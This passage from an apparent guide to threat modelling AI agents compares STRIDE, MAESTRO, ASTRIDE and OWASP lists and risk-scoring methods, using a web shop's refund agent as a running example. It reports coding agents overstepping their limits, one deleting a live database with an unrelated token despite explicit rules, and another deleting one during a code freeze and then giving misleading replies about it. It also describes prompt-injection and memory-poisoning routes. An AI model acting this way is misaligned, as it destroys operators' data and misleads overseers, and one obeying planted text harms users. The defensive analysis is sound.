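The tree helps explain why the attack can still succeed when the developer runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection. The sandbox closes the route through a posted command, but the email tool runs outside it and the chat app still loads images. Van hamme and colleagues therefore give the attack the same risk rating with or without the sandbox. To lower the rating, the developer has to close the other routes too. Blocking the hidden instructions would also work in principle, because the attacker needs both halves of the tree, but the agent has to read customers' emails and nothing reliably filters out such instructions.

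The harm at the top of a tree can occur without an attacker. In another of Van hamme and colleagues' examples, the developer makes a routine request and the model generates a database command that doesn't specify which bookings to change. The command then changes far more bookings than the developer meant, which could lead to mistaken refunds.

If the outcome at the top of the tree is vague, the rest of the tree will be too. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, suggests writing the outcome in the form that product teams use for new features, with a person, a goal and a result. For the shop, this might be: "As a dishonest customer, I want the agent to refund an order I didn't place, so that I get someone else's money." Schneider also recommends putting each agent in the system in the person's place twice, once as an agent that goes wrong by itself and once as an agent that somebody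 has hijacked. He says teams tend to forget the hijacked one. Like catalogues of attacks, trees leave out whatever their makers don't know about, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge.

### Following untrusted text to an action

A large system has too many possible outcomes for a team to draw a tree for each. The team can more quickly find the trees worth drawing by starting from each untrusted input and following the arrows to a *consequential action*, meaning one that is costly, regulated or hard to undo. At each step, the team asks what would stop a planted instruction from going further.

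Schneider divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. For the shop, a path through these zones might begin with a customer who writes that head office has approved all their future refunds (an input). The model treats this as a fact about the customer (planning) and requests that the scaffolding save it as a note (a tool). The note stays in storage after the conversation ends (memory). A month later, the same customer asks for a refund, the scaffolding adds the note to the prompt, and the model requests the payment.

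The team can then look for enforced limits along the path. If the refund tool checks the order and the amount, the false note can do little harm. If the model's judgement is the only check between the customer's message and the payment, the shop has found a threat it should deal with, whichever STRIDE category it belongs to.

### What critics say STRIDE misses

Critics make three main complaints about using STRIDE for agents. The first, from Bishop Fox, is that a data flow diagram gives each element a fixed role, while an agent can act as a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside party at once. For example, an approval database treats an agent that books business flights as trusted, but the agent may behave like an intruder if an airline's system sends it a reply containing an instruction to skip approval. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now assume from the start that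 their own agents are insider threats.

Bishop Fox accepts that STRIDE is enough for a simpler version where the agent only passes requests to an internal database. It argues that replacing that agent with an ordinary program would barely change the threats. This is true only if no outsider can write to the database. If airlines can edit their own entries in the list of approved vendors, one of those entries could contain an instruction to the agent.

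Schneider complains that STRIDE has no category for text that an attacker plants in an agent's memory today and that affects the agent's decisions next month. Schneider also objects that STRIDE has analysts examine parts separately, although an attack may chain permitted steps across several parts that each work correctly. In Schneider's hypothetical review of an office assistant, the mailbox requires a login, the search function filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and every tool checks permissions. Each part passes, but the assistant can still leak the company's email.

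EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, came to light in 2025. In *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on agents at the security non-profit OWASP, describes a variant of it. An attacker sends an email with hidden text. When the user later asks the copilot to summarise the conversation, the hidden text leads it to send out the whole conversation, including earlier attachments. Checking each of the copilot's permissions separately finds nothing wrong.

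The reply from STRIDE's defenders is that it still covers the system and only needs help with the model. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, argues that analysts should keep using STRIDE on everything and that data flow diagrams need no new symbols for language models. For the parts that call a model, he adds eight prompts:

- prompt injection
- hallucination, or output at odds with the facts
- anthropomorphisation, or expecting the model to behave like a person
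- answers that nobody can explain
- problems in the training data
- over-reliance on the model
- missing security engineering, meaning ordinary precautions that the team skipped
- biases

Shostack intends these as reminders, not as categories for sorting threats. The reminder about over-reliance includes asking which decisions the model makes and what it controls, which again brings up the refund tool.

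The two sides disagree less than they seem to. EchoLeak ends in information disclosure, a category STRIDE has always included, and Schneider says that analysts can find the attack by applying STRIDE to the whole path instead of each part. STRIDE has no instruction to connect the parts, but a team can add that step by tracing paths after checking each part. The participants also have a commercial interest, since Schneider and Bishop Fox sell security assessments and Shostack sells training.

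Published flaws give some support to both sides. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security notices about OpenClaw by the part of the system affected and the attacker's technique. Some recurring faults are ordinary ones that STRIDE should catch, such as sender identities that can change and a command filter that misreads commands. But the study also finds that attackers can link faults in different layers, partly because OpenClaw makes trust decisions in many separate places. It adds a stage called context manipulation to the usual attack sequence, because older descriptions of break-ins have nothing like it.

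STRIDE had weaknesses before teams applied it to AI agents. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Scandariato and others, which found that STRIDE took a relatively long time and that analysts using it tended to miss threats. If a team using it misses a threat to an agent, the cause may therefore be a general weakness of the method rather than something specific to AI.

### MAESTRO and ASTRIDE

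Some critics have built replacements or extensions. Ken Huang proposed the best known in February 2025, in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang argues that STRIDE and five other methods leave out attacks on machine learning, agents whose goals drift from their purpose, and agents that affect one another. His own framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers. Bishop Fox's flight-booking agent provides an example for each:

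| Layer | What it contains | Possible threat to the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Too many requests exhaust its computing power |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, memory and document search | Planted text makes the agent prefer an unapproved airline |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A compromised open-source library lets an attacker run code |
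| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An intruder steals the keys for buying flights |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | The agent sends staff data to an airline and monitoring misses it |
| 6. Security and compliance | Protections that apply across every layer | The agent has enough access to alter approvals |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and outside services | An airline's reply contains an instruction to skip approval |

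The team divides its system into these layers, looks for threats in each, and then looks for attacks that cross between them. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server at layer 4 and plants data at layer 2, which corrupts the model at layer 1 when the company next trains it. The team then assesses the risks, plans its response, and keeps watching for new threats.

MAESTRO works well as a checklist of places to look, because a team that thinks only about prompts could easily forget the servers or the logs. Its layers are less reliable for classifying threats. Bishop Fox puts the booking agent's excessive access to approvals under layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another. This inconsistency does no harm if somebody fixes the excessive access, but two teams could disagree about how many threats each layer has.

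Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, tried the MAESTRO framework on a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They confirmed two threats by carrying them out. Replayed traffic overloaded the agent and delayed its updates, and changes to its historical log corrupted its memory. The trial shows that a team can use MAESTRO on a working system. But STRIDE already covers both attacks, as denial of service and tampering, so they do little to support the paper's claim that STRIDE is inadequate.

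*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to STRIDE, keeping its six letters and adding an A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, corrupted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. The extra letter gives an analyst a reason to consider these attacks for every element. The new category overlaps with the old ones, so a team should expect some threats to appear twice. For example, a planted instruction that triggers a refund is both an agent-specific attack and an elevation of privilege.

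### The OWASP lists

Instead of reasoning from a drawing, a team can check its system against a list of common risks. OWASP has published such lists for web applications for many years. In December 2025 it released one for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced. The examples below come from that announcement and from Sotiropoulos' slides:

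| Risk | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives the agent a different aim | A copilot asked for a summary sends out attachments |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Told to clear out old items, an agent deletes current records |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access it shouldn't have | A powerful key passes to a less trusted agent, which makes private code public |
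| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component is malicious or altered | A tool's output contains what looks like the next instruction |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | An agent reads an attacker's web page and runs the script it recommends |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later work | Text planted in an assistant's memory changes its answers weeks later |
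| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without checking the sender or contents | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its instructions |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads other agents to shut down the network |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent's output looks reliable | A clerk pays a fraudster after a copilot reports that the payment passed its checks |
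| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, then gave misleading replies about it |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident or a demonstrated attack for six of these, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust. The case for including those four rests more on experts' judgement, though they may still be important. The items also overlap (EchoLeak could count as goal hijack or tool misuse), so the list is better for prompting ideas than for counting threats.

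OWASP has since updated its separate list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency is third, up from sixth in 2025. *Excessive agency* means that an AI system has more power to act than its job needs. The other seven, in order, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

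OWASP (2026) says that the project tested its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says in the announcement that the rankings match the incident data most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells products that address this risk, but the higher ranking also fits the reasoning about blast radius, or how much harm a hijacked agent could do. In 2026, OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs.

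In May 2026 OWASP linked its list for agents to AIUC-1, a standard that independent auditors use to certify agents. A team can now look up which of the standard's requirements are relevant to a threat it has found. OWASP warns that meeting a linked requirement may not be enough to address the threat, and it lists eight gaps in the standard. Schneider reports that by July the standard had partly filled several of these gaps but still did not require a switch to stop a compromised agent. A company that based its threat model on the auditor's checklist could therefore pass the audit without having such a switch.

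### Three methods tried on one company's system

All these methods look sensible in theory, so it is useful to compare them on a real system, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did in a paper published in July 2026. Their June 2025 literature search found 337 candidate papers, which they narrowed to eight. From those they chose three methods, all published in 2024. The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts to the data flow diagram, and software then suggests threats from public catalogues.

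A small or medium-sized company supplied the test system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers applied each method to four processes that involve AI and the flows in and out of them. They then compared the threats they found with OWASP's 2025 list for language models:

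| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
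| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine categories that applied, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. Only the STRIDE-based framework missed prompt injection, even though the system reads email from outsiders. This somewhat supports the critics, although the researchers tested one adaptation of STRIDE, not an experienced analyst using Shostack's extra prompts.

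All three methods found threats in what goes into a model or what someone could extract from it, but none found threats in how much power the system has, where its components came from, or what happens when people or other programs rely on its output. One of the missing categories, excessive agency, now ranks third on OWASP's list. A team using one of these methods would need to go through its inventory of tools and permissions separately and ask what each agent could do with them.

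In a survey, seven of the company's developers also rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every criterion, including the effort needed for regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people. The developers most valued learning about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks, and one admitted that the team would otherwise have missed the risk of leaks through cloud services. For regular use, they wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to their existing task-tracking software.

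These results come from one system, and a different one might have produced a different ranking. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP category and left a category out when the match was unclear. They counted categories rather than threats an attacker could use, since nobody tested the threats by attacking the system. ThreatFinderAI may have had an advantage because one of its source catalogues is another OWASP project. The developers read a report on the methods but didn't apply them, so their ratings are first impressions. All three methods date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how MAESTRO, ASTRIDE or MATRA would have done.

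### Automating the work

The developers had good reason to prefer a method with software support, because drawing and checking dozens of flows by hand takes time, and the result goes out of date when somebody gives the agent a new tool. Bandara and colleagues designed ASTRIDE to automate the whole job. Three models that can interpret images each examine a diagram and list threats, and a fourth combines their lists into one threat model.

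Bandara and colleagues trained the three models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams and answers, holding back a sixth for testing. They describe the results as accurate, but a good result shows only that a model has learned to match the generated answers. The model may still miss a threat in a real company's diagram, which will be messier and may leave things out.

Other tools start from the program's code instead of a diagram that somebody has to keep up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes one called TITO, which sorts the threats it finds by MAESTRO layer. It can run each time programmers change the code, which would help keep the threat model current, but this account comes from one of the tool's makers.

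An automated analysis can also look finished when it isn't. Shostack recalls a student on a training course who called a language model's diagram "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter. If the shop's team accepted such a diagram, nothing in it would prompt them to ask whether the refund tool should trust the model's request.

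## Ranking the risks by the harm they could do

A threat model for a single agent can contain dozens of threats, and the shop's programmers can't fix them all this month, so they need to decide which to fix first. Security teams have traditionally ranked threats by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, then combining the two into a score. With agents, the estimate of harm is usually more reliable, because the shop can look up what its agent can reach but has little basis for guessing how often somebody will hijack it.

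### Likelihood times impact

The classic formula appears in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a 2003 chapter for web developers:

*risk = probability × damage potential*

The team scores each risk's probability and potential damage from 1 to 10, where 10 means near certainty for probability and a catastrophe for damage. It multiplies the two scores to get a result between 1 and 100, which it rates as high, medium or low. It deals with high risks as soon as possible and may leave low ones alone if fixing them would cost too much.

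According to the chapter, a near-certain threat with minimal damage scores 10 × 1 = 10, the same as a very unlikely catastrophe at 1 × 10. In the shop, an agent that often misquotes the returns policy could score the same as a leak of every customer's address. Treating the two as equal might suit a company large enough to absorb either loss, but it makes little sense if one leak could close the business.

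The scores also aren't proportional to real quantities. A near-certain event may be thousands of times as likely as a very unlikely one, yet its score is only ten times as high. Two threats with the same score could therefore cost very different amounts in an average year. If a team has figures in real units, such as leaks per year and dollars per leak, multiplying those works better.

### DREAD

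Colleagues rarely agree on a single number for damage or probability. Microsoft's answer at the time was DREAD, which replaces the two numbers with five narrower ones. The 2003 chapter rates each from 1 to 3:

| What the team rates | Scores 3 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | The attacker can take full control | Only trivial information leaks |
| Reproducibility | The attack works every time | The attack is very hard to repeat |
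| Exploitability | A novice programmer could do it quickly | It takes an extremely skilled person every time |
| Affected users | It affects all users or key customers | It affects very few users |
| Discoverability | Published information explains the attack | The flaw is obscure |

The team adds the five ratings. A total of 12 to 15 is high risk, 8 to 11 is medium and 5 to 7 is low. In the chapter's examples, SQL injection scores 14 and stealing passwords by monitoring the network scores 12. People still teach the method, sometimes with a different scale. *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a chapter from a University of Wisconsin course, rates each item from 0 to 10.

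Damage is only one of the five ratings, so a trivial attack can rank above a serious one. A web page that makes a copilot tell a joke about leeks does trivial damage (1), but if the trick works reliably, needs no skill, could affect any user and is well documented (3 each), it totals 13, which is high. For an email that makes the shop's agent send out its customer list, the damage rating is only 2, because Microsoft's table gives that score to leaks of sensitive information. If the model resists most attempts (1) and a successful one takes some skill (2), the total is 11, which is medium, even with 3s for affected users and discoverability.

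Adam Shostack describes other problems with scoring in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Raters disagree most about scores in the middle of the scale, and people tend to underestimate how easy the flaws in their own product are to find. Discoverability can also go from 1 to 10 in a day if somebody publishes the flaw. A team that fixes everything above 6.5 might then need an urgent update for a flaw it scored at 5.5. After repeated conflicts like this, Microsoft switched to a "bug bar", a set of agreed rules about which kinds of flaw it must fix.

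Shostack also objects that DREAD measures only severity, while a team has to consider what a fix would require as well. A flaw with the top score may be part of a feature the company won't remove, and a wrongly set permission on a storage folder may take minutes to correct whatever its score.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has developed a newer score specifically for agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts from CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. AIVSS adds an "uplift" for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful, then reduces the total if controls are in place:

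*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The factor sum comes from ten features of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The right-hand column gives plausible ratings for the shop's agent before anyone adds limits:

| Factor | Scores 1 if | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
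| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and the guards are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles as it runs | 0 |
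| Multi-agent | It works in a complex system of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

These add up to 5.5. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed explanation exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because a prompt injection is often just text that anyone can copy. If the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the uplift is 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1. With no controls, the mitigation factor is 1, so the AIVSS score is 8.1, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

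AIVSS is most useful when a flaw has a low CVSS score but an agent makes it much more serious. OWASP gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 that rises to 7.1 in an agent. A programmer looking only at the CVSS score would probably fix this flaw last. Most of the risk comes from the agent's autonomy, memory and tools, so OWASP recommends restricting those instead of concentrating on the flaw.

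The mitigation factor is less convincing. It is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, so even an excellent control cuts the score by only a third, from 8.1 to 5.4 in the shop's case. A control that limited a possible leak to one customer's record instead of every customer's would get the same reduction as any other strong control, unless the assessor also lowered the CVSS score or the rating for tools. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and says it reflects the designers' consensus, pending data from real deployments.

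OWASP also warns against reading much into the decimals. A team should treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as different because they fall in different bands. A company with a dozen Critical findings therefore couldn't use the scores to rank them. To help with this, OWASP is working on decision trees based on SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), in which a team decides what to fix by answering questions about its own situation.

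### Putting impact first

For AI systems at large scale, Microsoft now recommends ranking threats by impact alone instead of multiplying impact by likelihood. Its article on assessing AI risks uses likelihood only to choose the kind of response. A person might review a rare but severe failure, while a frequent one needs an automatic control. Every threat needs a planned response, even if it is unlikely.

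The article's main reason is scale. A service with a million interactions a day should expect a one-in-a-million failure daily, and Microsoft notes that a global service could see it thousands of times a day. This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "one in a million", but the formula can account for scale if it uses the number of failures per year instead of the chance per interaction. A team that multiplied a thousand failures a day by a severe impact would get an enormous risk and wouldn't dismiss it. The argument is also weaker for a small business. At 10,000 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 100 days.

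Microsoft also argues, more convincingly, that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood creates false comfort and pressure to dismiss severe threats. The low likelihood is often a guess that nobody can check until the harm has happened. It can also change suddenly, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it a thousand times. If the guess is a hundred times too low, the calculated risk is too. The team's estimate of impact can also be wrong, but somebody can check it by looking at the agent's permissions.

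Microsoft's advice on responses needs an exception, because human review suits a rare failure only if the reviewer can act before the harm is done. An agent can email a customer list in seconds, and the shop can't get it back. To prevent harm like that, the shop needs an enforced limit or an approval step before the action, even if it expects the failure to be rare.

### Why estimates of attackers' skill go out of date

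In 2026, the fact that only a few experts could carry out an attack is a weaker reason to rank it low than it used to be. DREAD's exploitability rating and many informal estimates of likelihood can lead a team to rank it that way, because they depend on how skilled the attacker has to be.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave the results for a much harder range. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, which was a small, weakly defended network, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

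A model attacking Zero Energy had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password for the fictional company's research network. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

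Real attackers would face conditions that the test left out. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The testers disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no person or AI was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. The test also did not measure how easily somebody could hijack an agent with a planted instruction. It does show that work recently limited to skilled specialists can now cost less than a night in a hotel, at least for someone with access to such a model without its safeguards.

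Real attacks also provide some evidence. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers are using familiar weaknesses, but AI lets them work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. After the AISI result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their "risk calculus".

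On the 2003 scale, an attack that once needed an extremely skilled person but now needs only a novice scores two points higher for exploitability. That would raise the total from 10 to 12, and the rating from medium to high, even if the shop's system and the number of customer records the shop could lose stayed the same.

### Three measures of what an agent could do

A team that ranks risks by impact needs a consistent way to describe impact. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security chiefs offers three measures, none of which requires estimating likelihood.

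An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. This is roughly what the shop recorded in its inventory. The *effective blast radius* is the harm the agent could still do with the organisation's controls in place. Only enforced limits should count, because a detector may make hijacks rarer, but a hijack it misses can do as much damage as before. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another person or system has to make an independent decision.

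OpenAI illustrates these with an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad, because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one by itself. But it has already read the records, and approving messages doesn't stop data from leaving in other ways, such as in a web address containing a customer's details. Approval therefore reduces the blast radius less than it seems to.

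For the shop's agent, the second and third measures depend on details that are easy to miss. If the refund tool rejects any single refund over $100 but the agent can issue a thousand refunds overnight, the maximum completed effect is $100,000. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce it, as would a rule that pauses refunds after the first twenty until someone looks at them.

These measures are good for comparing two versions of an agent, or two agents that do similar work. They don't put different kinds of harm on a common scale, so managers still have to decide whether losing $50,000 is worse than leaking a thousand addresses. Crown jewels analysis can help them decide because it requires managers to state beforehand how much each objective matters.

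### When several risks are severe

Impact-first ranking can leave many risks tied for first place, because an agent with access to a mailbox, a customer database and a payment account can do severe harm in many ways. The shop then still doesn't know which risk to address first. Microsoft's article gives no rule for breaking these ties, but the other sources suggest several.

OpenAI recommends looking at which effects the agent can complete without another decision and how hard they would be to reverse. If two risks are equally severe, the shop could start with the one that a customer's email can trigger without any further decision. A leaked address can't be made private again, but the payment company may be able to recover a refund, so the leak would usually come before a refund that does similar harm. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards. An error that slowly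 corrupts order records for months could deserve attention before one that takes the website down, since somebody will notice the outage within minutes.

At this stage, the team can still use likelihood to order risks it considers equally serious. It doesn't need a precise figure to see that one attack requires only an email, while another requires breaking into a supplier first. This rough comparison does less damage than a guessed probability in a formula, because it can't move a risk above a more serious one.

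The effort a fix takes also matters, as Shostack says about DREAD. If the first item on the list takes three months and the second takes an afternoon, it makes sense to do the second one first. Some controls also help against several threats at once. Limiting which records the agent can look up helps against a planted email, a false note in its memory and a mistake by the model, so it's worth more than its effect on any one of them.

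The team should agree on its tie-breakers before it ranks the risks. Otherwise people will be tempted to choose tie-breakers that favour the work they already wanted to do.

The team also needs a limit on what counts as a severe risk, because with enough imagination, almost any agent could contribute to a disaster. It seems reasonable to count a risk only if the team can draw a path on its diagram from an input or a mistake to the harm, using permissions the agent already has. If the agent isn't connected to the payment system, the team can leave refund theft off the list until it is.

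### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A support agent reads 10,000 customer emails a day, can look up any of 200,000 customer records and can issue refunds. Suppose that 1 email in 100,000 hijacks it. The number of hijacks in a year is then:

10,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000 = 36.5

The shop buys a detector that stops 90% of the hijacks, which leaves an average of 3.65 a year. Each of these can still expose all 200,000 records. If the hijacks are independent of one another, the chance of a year without any is about 2.6%. To reduce the chance of at least one hijack in a year to 1%, the detector would have to stop about 99.97% of them.

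Suppose the shop instead changes the lookup tool to return only the record of the customer who sent the email. The agent still gets hijacked 36.5 times a year, but each hijack now exposes at most one record. If the attacker wrote from their own address, that record is their own and they learn nothing new. The limit depends on the shop confirming who sent the email, because attackers can forge a sender's address.

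Refunds need their own limit. Suppose the payment account holds $50,000 and a hijacked agent could pay all of it out before anybody noticed. The shop sets a cap of $100 on the refunds that any one email can trigger. The controls now compare as follows:

| Controls in place | Hijacks a year | Most records exposed per hijack | Most money lost per hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 200,000 | $50,000 |
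| Detector | 3.65 | 200,000 | $50,000 |
| Lookup limit | 36.5 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Refund cap | 36.5 | 200,000 | $100 |
| Lookup limit and refund cap | 36.5 | 1 | $100 |
| All three | 3.65 | 1 | $100 |

The leak ranks first because it could affect 200,000 people and the shop couldn't undo it. Theft through refunds ranks second, because the loss is smaller and the shop might recover some of it. A third risk involves no attacker. The agent might give a wrong answer about returns in, say, 1 reply out of 200, and each one might cost $5 to fix.

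The shop should therefore build the lookup limit first and the refund cap second. If the cap is only a setting in the payment company's software, somebody should switch it on immediately while the programmers work on the lookup tool. The detector comes third. Once both limits are in place, refund theft at this rate could cost at most 36.5 × $100, or $3,650 a year. The detector would reduce that to $365, a saving of $3,285, so it might not be worth buying for this purpose alone.

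The weakest assumption is the steady rate of 36.5 hijacks. An attacker who got $100 from one email would send more. A cap on refunds per email doesn't limit the total, so the shop should also cap the agent's total daily refunds.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the hijack rate is much lower than the shop first thought. To compare the impact-first order with the classic formula, the three risks need a common unit, so assume also that each leaked record costs the shop $10 in notifying customers and lost business. A leak of the whole list would cost $2 million. At 50 a day, the wrong answers cost $91,250 a year. With no controls in place, and assuming that every hijack does its worst, the formula gives these yearly losses:

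| Risk | Worst single event | 1 hijack in 100,000 emails | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of all records | $2 million | $73 million | $730,000 | $73,000 |
| Theft through refunds | $50,000 | $1,825,000 | $18,250 | $1,825 |
| Wrong answers about returns | $5 | $91,250 | $91,250 | $91,250 |

The $73 million is unrealistically high, since leaking the same list 36 times would hardly do 36 times the harm, but the order of the risks is still informative. At the original rate, the formula and the impact-first method rank the risks in the same order. At 1 hijack in 10 million emails, the formula ranks wrong answers above refund theft. At 1 in 100 million, or about one hijack every 27 years, it also ranks them above the leak. The impact-first order is the same at all three rates.

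The shop might reasonably follow the formula's last ranking and fix the wrong answers first if it could survive a $2 million loss and knew that the leak would happen once in 27 years. But it has no practical way to tell which ranking the formula supports, because that depends on whether hijacks happen once in 10 million emails or once in 100 million. At 10,000 emails a day, it would wait years to see a single hijack at either rate.

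Impact-first ranking has its own difficulty, because the result depends on what the team counts as one event. If all the wrong answers come from one outdated policy document, the shop could count a year of them as a single $91,250 failure, which is worse than the $50,000 refund theft. Grouping harms makes sense when they share a cause and would continue until somebody noticed. The shop would then correct the document before capping refunds, which is probably the right order anyway because the correction is quick.

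None of this changes which control the programmers should build first. Every hijack-related risk falls by the same proportion when the hijack rate falls, so the leak remains a bigger risk than refund theft whatever the rate. A change in the possible harm can reverse that order. If the records held only order numbers and delivery dates, and a leak cost 10 cents a record, losing all 200,000 would cost $20,000. That is less than the $50,000 in the payment account, so the shop should then build the refund cap before the lookup limit.

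## Limiting what an agent can access and do

The lookup limit and the refund cap are enforced limits. A company can also enforce limits on the agent's account, its credentials, each request it makes, the machine it runs on and its network connection, and in the systems it acts on. Each limit prevents only some kinds of harm. Two accidents, neither involving an attacker, show what can happen when the limits are too loose.

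### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account of how the company's coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an API token in an unrelated file. Such a token is a string of characters that gives software access to an online service, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to pick up cars. Crane said the project's settings had included explicit safety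 rules for the agent.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane said that the backups were gone too, but Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite.

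Judging by Abdelwahab's description, two limits could have reduced the harm. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. Railway's dashboard also delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its API, the interface for other programs, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

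A similar accident happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. The agent could still write to the database during the freeze, and a read-only credential would have prevented the deletion.

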